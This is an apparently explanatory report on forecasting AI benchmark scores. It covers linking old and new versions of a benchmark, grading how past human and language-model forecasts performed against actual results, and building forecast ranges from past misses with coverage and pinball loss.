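Their average change is −13, which would put Astra at 48 on the new version. It scored 53, so the link's estimate is 5 points too low. Astra did especially well on some of the new tests, and no link based on total scores could have predicted that.

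The three models' scores are also too close together to show whether β is 1. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, provides a little more evidence. It scored 51 in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 38 on version 4.3, also a change of −13. That fits a β near 1, although the July score comes from version 4.1, which predates the change of marking model.

Costa estimated such a slope for METR's time horizons. Seven models have results on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1, and on a logarithmic scale the slope between them is 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out one model at a time gives slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. These values are all above 1, so adding a constant on the log scale is not enough to convert old scores to new ones. If one model's horizon is 16 times another's on the old version, the estimated ratio on the new one is about 28, with a 95% interval from 17 to 47. Adding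 only a constant would keep the ratio at 16 and underestimate past growth.

The estimate agrees with METR's own figures, in which the doubling time since 2023 shortens from 165 to 131 days, implying growth about 1.26 times as fast. Both calculations use METR's measurements, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Costa's fit also treats the old horizons as exact. Random errors in them flatten the fitted line, so the true slope could be steeper.

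Whether a shift is enough to relate old scores to new ones can depend on the scale. Costa also compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 in logits, 1.312 in plain percentages and 1.984 in logarithms. The logit slope is close to 1, as a simple shift would produce, but its 95% interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159. With so few models, the slope had to differ from 1 by about 25% for either comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

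Detecting a departure of 10% would take about 23 shared models for the MMLU pair and 31 for METR's, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Choosing models of very different ability would reduce those numbers. The standard error of the slope is

s/√(Σ(x − x̄)²)

where s is the typical distance of the models from the line, x is a model's old score on the chosen scale and x̄ is the average of those scores. Doubling the spread of the old scores therefore helps as much as having four times as many models. Costa's paper is a preprint by a single author, and its slopes rest on six or seven models each, so 1.206 is better evidence that METR's scale stretched than of exactly how much.

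### Before blending two results

A forecaster should check that both results come from the same source and the same version of the test, with the same harness, token budget and scorer. The token budget includes the model's reasoning setting and the number of attempts. For ratings based on comparisons between models, the scorer includes the reference point that fixes the scale. For example, in version 4.1 of its index, Artificial Analysis fixed the scale of GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, by setting human experts at 1000. It later set the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 instead.

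If the test conditions differ, the best remedy is to use the old model's score under the new conditions. Artificial Analysis retested Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 for version 4.3, so their scores can be compared directly with Astra's. Copying the official total is safer than rebuilding it from its components. Raschka copies it because Artificial Analysis freezes one component of the total, while the published rating for that component can keep changing.

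Without a retest, the forecaster can measure each gain within one version and add the gains, or use a link. An error in the link matters most when the forecast depends heavily on the linked score. With Astra included, the four changes between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3 have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. An error of that size moves a last-value forecast by the full 2.6 points, but moves a 5/4/3 blend by 0.65 points if it affects only the oldest score. When too few models are shared to make a link, leaving out the old score may be safer.

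Scores from a single source are easier to compare, but any bias in that source's tests affects all of them. Of the 71 quantitative results that Costa examined, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. These 52 share tasks and methods, so their agreement on a trend is much weaker evidence than agreement among 52 independent measurements would be.

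## How accurate have forecasts made in advance been, and how wide should their ranges be?

Most of the errors reported so far come from backtests, in which the forecasters could already see the scores they were predicting. Forecasts published before the results are a harder test. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues followed their backtest with forecasts of this kind, using release dates and Elo ratings to predict January 2026 scores on three benchmarks for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The benchmarks were SWE-benchVerified, which tests software repairs; Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions; and RE-Bench, seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the level of human experts.

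For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they made one forecast for a simple agent and another for the best public tools. The simple agent had a command line, Python and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. They forecast that it would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, and that the best tools would raise those scores to 87% and 66%. They made a single forecast of 0.73 for RE-Bench.

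The nearest results are the best scores at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives as 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 82% on Cybench and 1.13 on RE-Bench. Compared with these scores, the best-tools forecast was 6.1 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench, and the RE-Bench forecast was 0.40 too low.

These comparisons are fairest for the best-tools forecasts, which predicted the best public result with any software. Even so, the size of the error depends on the source. The highest 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified in Kaliaperumal's list is 76.8%, for Claude Opus 4.5, which would make the forecast 10 points too high. The RE-Bench result is less comparable because Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks.

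Nobody appears to have run the simple agent on the models of late 2025, so its forecasts can't be graded properly. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a different agent, 23 points above the forecast of 54%, but the change of agent could account for the gap. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the simple agent solved 33% of the tasks and the best public agent solved 62.2%.

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would pass certain levels. They expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. In Kaliaperumal's list, GPT-5.5 scored 85.1% in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 95%. That was a good forecast for one made more than a year ahead. They expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench in December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that score by the end of 2025. The interval of nearly eight years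 was almost certain to contain the answer, but it was too wide to be much use for planning.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The publication AI Digest asked its readers to forecast scores on the same three benchmarks, as well as FrontierMath and OSWorld, which tests everyday computer tasks. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model during those weeks, and the starting scores in the table include o3's results.

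| Benchmark | Starting score | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the four percentage benchmarks, the survey median had a mean absolute error of 10.1 points and a bias of +6.6. A forecast that repeated the last value would have missed by 30.3 points on average. The Pimpale team's statistical method did slightly better than the survey on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but much worse on RE-Bench.

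Most of these benchmarks were too new to have a reliable trend of their own to compare with the survey. A crude substitute is to multiply the odds of success on every benchmark by the same factor. A factor of 5 gives a mean absolute error of 13.0 points. Even the best factor, about 8, gives an error of 11.6 points, and nobody could have known that factor beforehand. A common factor does badly because progress was uneven. The odds rose more than eightfold on Cybench and OSWorld, but only 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified and 2.2-fold on FrontierMath.

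Extending the trend in past scores would have helped with forecasting Cybench, though. Epoch AI read the explanations that some respondents gave and found that many had instead based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed. Others thought that developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

On FrontierMath, extrapolating from the latest jump would have made forecasts less accurate. The record rose from 2% to about 24% within a month of the benchmark's release, and Epoch AI's review reports that its author had expected well over 50% by the end of the year. Part of the jump came from a change in who ran the test. OpenAI's own test gave o3 about 25%, while Epoch AI's highest result for it was 18.7%.

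The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But respondents who expected this later did about equally well on the benchmark questions, so general optimism about AI progress doesn't explain the survey's accuracy.

### Other forecasts by people

Earlier forecasters did much worse. In 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1% on MMLU in June 2022 (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). The results were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide some distributions could be, but the forecaster Eli Lifland thought the MATH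 result would probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

The MATH forecast was 38 points too low because the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline. The record until then was about 7%, so with a deadline one day earlier, the same forecast would have been almost 6 points too high. The best score on a benchmark can stay flat for months and then jump, so a forecast's range has to allow for both.

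A year later, some forecasts had proved much more accurate than others. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports a MATH record of 69.6% for June 2023. That was near the middle of the distribution Steinhardt had published the previous summer, and the MMLU result was only moderately above the middle. Forecasters on the website Metaculus did slightly better. When Steinhardt made his forecast, Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5%, about 14 points below the 86.4% that GPT-4 reached. In a separate tournament, superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, at first gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would pass 55% by 2024.

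Forecasters have continued to underestimate scores on some hard benchmarks. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

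The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks came from solving four more problems on a test of only 15. A reader pointed out below the article that the leading models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. If the 15 problems were a random sample of similar ones, five successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, because it was for the best score, which the institute says can no longer be below 33%. A last-value forecast of one problem in 15, or 7%, would have been further off.

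The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was instead too high on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that the best score was 74.5%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points instead of 10.5. The scenario, the survey and the Pimpale team all forecast too high on this benchmark, but their errors are not independent, because all the forecasts date from the same few months, and the scenario and some of the survey's respondents started from o3's score of about 72%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks kept scores near 80%, because only 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty according to other analyses.

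The project also graded its forecast of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the project's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the project originally published, which contained an error. The forecast therefore looks nearly perfect when judged by the model run, but far too fast when judged by the published graph. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives later predictions of METR's horizon by the institute's panel.

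Forecasts have erred in both directions, so a forecaster can't correct them by subtracting a constant bias. The forecasts that missed by a wide margin on MATH, Cybench and LiveCodeBench Pro were all too low, and were made when models were failing most of those tasks. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, made when the record already exceeded 70%, were too high. An analysis of 64 older Metaculus questions found weak and inconclusive signs of bias towards faster progress, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). A participant in the AI Digest survey graded her own answers for the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that her benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high.

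For 2026, the same forecaster predicted a top ECI score of 169. The trend gives almost the same figure, since GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.07 in December 2025 and a year's gain of 14 points brings that to 169.07. Both forecasts were about 5 points too low, as Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November 2026, although in a later edition of the index.

### Forecasts by language models

GPT-5 has outperformed human experts at one kind of score prediction. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRECOG, a data set of 2,290 published test results. For each result, a language model described the test and how the researchers ran it, leaving out the test's name and all results. GPT-5 predicted the score from this description alone.

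On 140 of these results, GPT-5's predictions missed by 13.6 points on average. Six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in the field, each predicted 20 of the results and missed by 19.6 points on average. Always predicting the average of the 140 scores would have given an average error of 21.7 points, only 2.1 more than the experts' error. But only one expert predicted each result, whereas the AI Digest figures are medians of hundreds of answers. Pooling several experts' predictions would probably have reduced their error too.

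Forecasting scores in PRECOG is a different problem from forecasting the next generation's scores from the last generation's. In PRECOG the model already exists and the test is unfamiliar, so the forecaster has to judge, for example, how much harder a multiple-choice test becomes with ten options instead of five. In the 2025 part of the data, the model was almost always GPT-4 or GPT-4o. With a successor model, the forecaster knows the test but not how much the developer has improved the model. GPT-5's 13.6 points therefore can't be compared with the survey's 10.1, and they aren't evidence that GPT-5 could forecast GPT-6's score.

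The main threat to such a study is that the language model may already have seen the answers. When Park and colleagues let GPT-5 use ordinary web search, it could identify the source paper in about 70% of the cases they checked, so they switched to a search tool that blocked those papers. They also tested GPT-5 on 79 results from papers released in September 2025, before search engines had indexed them. With search, GPT-5 missed by an average of 14.0 points, compared with 25.5 for a constant guess, so memory can't account for most of its advantage.

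GPT-5's confidence ratings also gave some indication of which forecasts were likely to be accurate. On the 23 new results where its confidence was above 50%, its forecasts were off by 9.3 points on average.

Language models have done worse at predicting whether and when research will succeed. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from eight fields. GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, while always answering no would have been right 57% of the time. All six models predicted later dates, on average, than the actual ones, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months.

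The second finding is weaker than it looks because the data contain only advances that had happened by March 2026. This would make even an unbiased forecaster seem to predict dates that are too late. If a forecaster gives realistic dates for ten projects and only the fastest four finish before the data end, those four will on average have finished earlier than predicted.

### Building a range from past misses

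A single number is an incomplete forecast, because the reader can't tell whether a miss of five points would be ordinary or astonishing. The simplest way to build a range is to add a method's past misses to its new forecast. In the test on Claude Opus and GPT models, the ten misses of the last value plus drift were, from lowest to highest,

−4.35, −1.89, −0.74, −0.23, +0.09, +0.19, +1.02, +1.55, +2.05, +2.54

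The same method forecast 163.33 for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166, a miss of +2.67. Adding the lowest and highest misses to the forecast gives a range of 158.98 to 165.87, and dropping the extreme miss on each side narrows it to 161.44 to 165.38. Astra's score was above both ranges, but only 0.13 above the wider one. If the forecast starts from the revised score of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the miss shrinks to about 1.7 and both ranges contain the result.

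Coverage is the share of results that fall inside a forecaster's ranges. If someone's 80% ranges contain the result only half the time, they are too narrow. The narrower range above contains eight of the ten past misses and therefore looks like an 80% range. But those same ten misses determined its ends, so a new miss is less likely to fall inside. Suppose that the new miss is equally likely to take any place in the order when it joins n old ones. The chance that it falls between the kth lowest and the kth highest is

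(n + 1 − 2k)/(n + 1)

With n = 10, this is 9/11, or 82%, for the full range (k = 1) and 7/11, or 64%, for the narrower one (k = 2). A 90% range needs at least 19 past misses, and a 95% range at least 39.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave ranges of about the right width overall. Their 80% ranges contained the result 87% of the time on each of RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench, for an average of 81%. That average covers 684 ranges but only five results, so one more surprising result like the one on Cybench would have lowered it noticeably.

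Coverage has an obvious weakness as a grade, since a range from 0 to 300 would contain every ECI score. Pinball loss, which Zhang and colleagues used to fit their ceilings, also penalizes width. Let q be the value that a forecaster expects the result to stay below with probability τ, and let y be the result. The loss is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

An 80% range has its lower end at τ = 0.1 and its upper end at τ = 0.9. Adding the losses for the two ends gives a simple rule:

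loss = 0.1 × width + distance by which the result falls outside

The table applies it to Astra's score of 166.

| Range for Astra | Width | Distance outside | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163.33 only | 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 161.44 to 165.38 | 3.94 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| 158.98 to 165.87 | 6.89 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| 150 to 180 | 30 | 0 | 3.00 |

The range from 150 to 180 contains the result but has the highest loss. One result isn't enough to tell which of the two middle ranges is better, and the ten old misses don't help, because both ranges have an average loss of 0.69 on them. All of the wider range's loss comes from its width, while 0.39 of the narrower range's loss comes from width and 0.30 from the two misses outside it. Any lower end between −4.35 and −1.89 would give the same average loss, so the data leave the lower end of an 80% range uncertain by about 2.5 points.

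The ten misses provide even less information about rarer events. If one forecast in 20 has a very large miss, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten independent forecasts will include none. These ten misses are also related, so they provide less information than ten independent ones would.

A range built from short forecasts will also be too narrow for long ones. The ten gaps between models averaged 69 days. Noise in the two scores adds about the same error however long the gap is, with a standard deviation of roughly 1.8 points. An error in the growth rate, however, builds up with time. If the rate is uncertain by 2.7 points a year, as the spread among five developers suggested, that adds 0.5 points after 69 days and 2.7 after a year. The combined standard deviation after a year is √(1.8² + 2.7²), or about 3.2 points, so a 90% range extends about 5.3 points on each side of the forecast.

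To get a range for a single benchmark, a forecaster can convert the ends of the ECI range to scores on that benchmark. On ARC-AGI, for example, a model with a forecast ECI of 150 should score 72%. The narrower set of misses gives an ECI range of 148.1 to 152.1, which converts to scores of 64% to 80%. That score range is too narrow, because models of equal general ability often differ by 10 points or more on one benchmark.

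### Allowing for a change in trend

None of the ten misses followed a change as large as the arrival of reasoning models, when o1 scored more than 8 points above the old trend. Stretching the whole range to cover such a case would make it too wide in ordinary months. It is better to give the change its own probability, p, and combine two distributions:

chance of a miss below x = (1 − p) × F(x) + p × G(x)

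F describes misses while the old trend continues, and G describes misses after a change. We assume that F is a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.93, the root mean square of the ten misses. For G, we assume that a new training method adds 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The table shows the resulting 90% range for Astra.

| Chance of a change | Lower end | Upper end |
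|---|---|---|
| 0% | 160.2 | 166.5 |
| 5% | 160.2 | 167.3 |
| 10% | 160.3 | 168.6 |
| 20% | 160.3 | 170.4 |

The upper end of the range rises quickly, while the lower end hardly moves. With a 10% chance of a change, the middle of the distribution rises by only about 0.2 points, so the central forecast can stay almost the same. A forecaster who also fears a sudden slowdown can add a third distribution below zero.

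The value of p is mostly a matter of judgement, but past data give a starting point. Epoch AI's two trend lines cover about 21 two-month periods from March 2023 to September 2026, with one clear break. Adding one to the number of breaks and two to the number of periods, a standard rule for rare events, gives 2/23, or about 9%. One break is very weak evidence, and anyone who knows that a new training method is in use should choose a higher figure.

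### What makes a backtest look too good

Revised data is a common reason that a backtest's errors are too small, which makes any range built from them too narrow. The ten misses, for example, are based on ECI values that forecasters didn't have at the time. Results can change too. Epoch AI corrected the best OSWorld score for 2025 from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the survey's miss from 6.3 points to 12.6. OSWorld's tasks also changed during the year, with a major update in July, so the starting and final scores come from partly different tests.

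Choosing which models to include after seeing their scores can have a larger effect. A forecaster could leave out GPT-5.1 as a target by arguing that it was a minor update of GPT-5. That would remove the drift method's worst miss and reduce the root mean square error from 1.93 to 1.43 points. The most negative error would then be −1.89 instead of −4.35. The argument may be reasonable, but it is only fair if the forecaster makes it before seeing the score.

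Errors also look smaller when a forecaster tunes a method on the same period used to test it. Suppose 20 methods are equally good, and chance shifts each one's measured error by about 0.4 points, which is typical when averaging ten errors like these. If those shifts are independent, the best-scoring method will look about 0.75 points better than it is, so a true mean absolute error of 1.5 points would appear to be about 0.75. The real effect is smaller because methods tested on the same models share some of these chance shifts, but it grows as forecasters try more settings. They can avoid this problem by choosing settings on earlier models and testing on later ones only once.

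The same problem affects rankings of forecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters, many of them language models, on the public leaderboard ForecastBench. Most of those with enough resolved questions did worse than the market prices they had been given as a starting point. Two came close to showing a convincing lead over the prices, but neither did after a correction for the number of forecasters tested.

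Backtests of language models have the additional problem of leaked answers, which a cut-off date doesn't always prevent. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several analyses, casts doubt on claims that language models match the best human forecasters, because many of those claims rest on questions whose answers were already public. The safest protection for a benchmark forecast is to publish it before the model comes out, together with its range, the predecessor, the edition of the data and the test conditions that will count.
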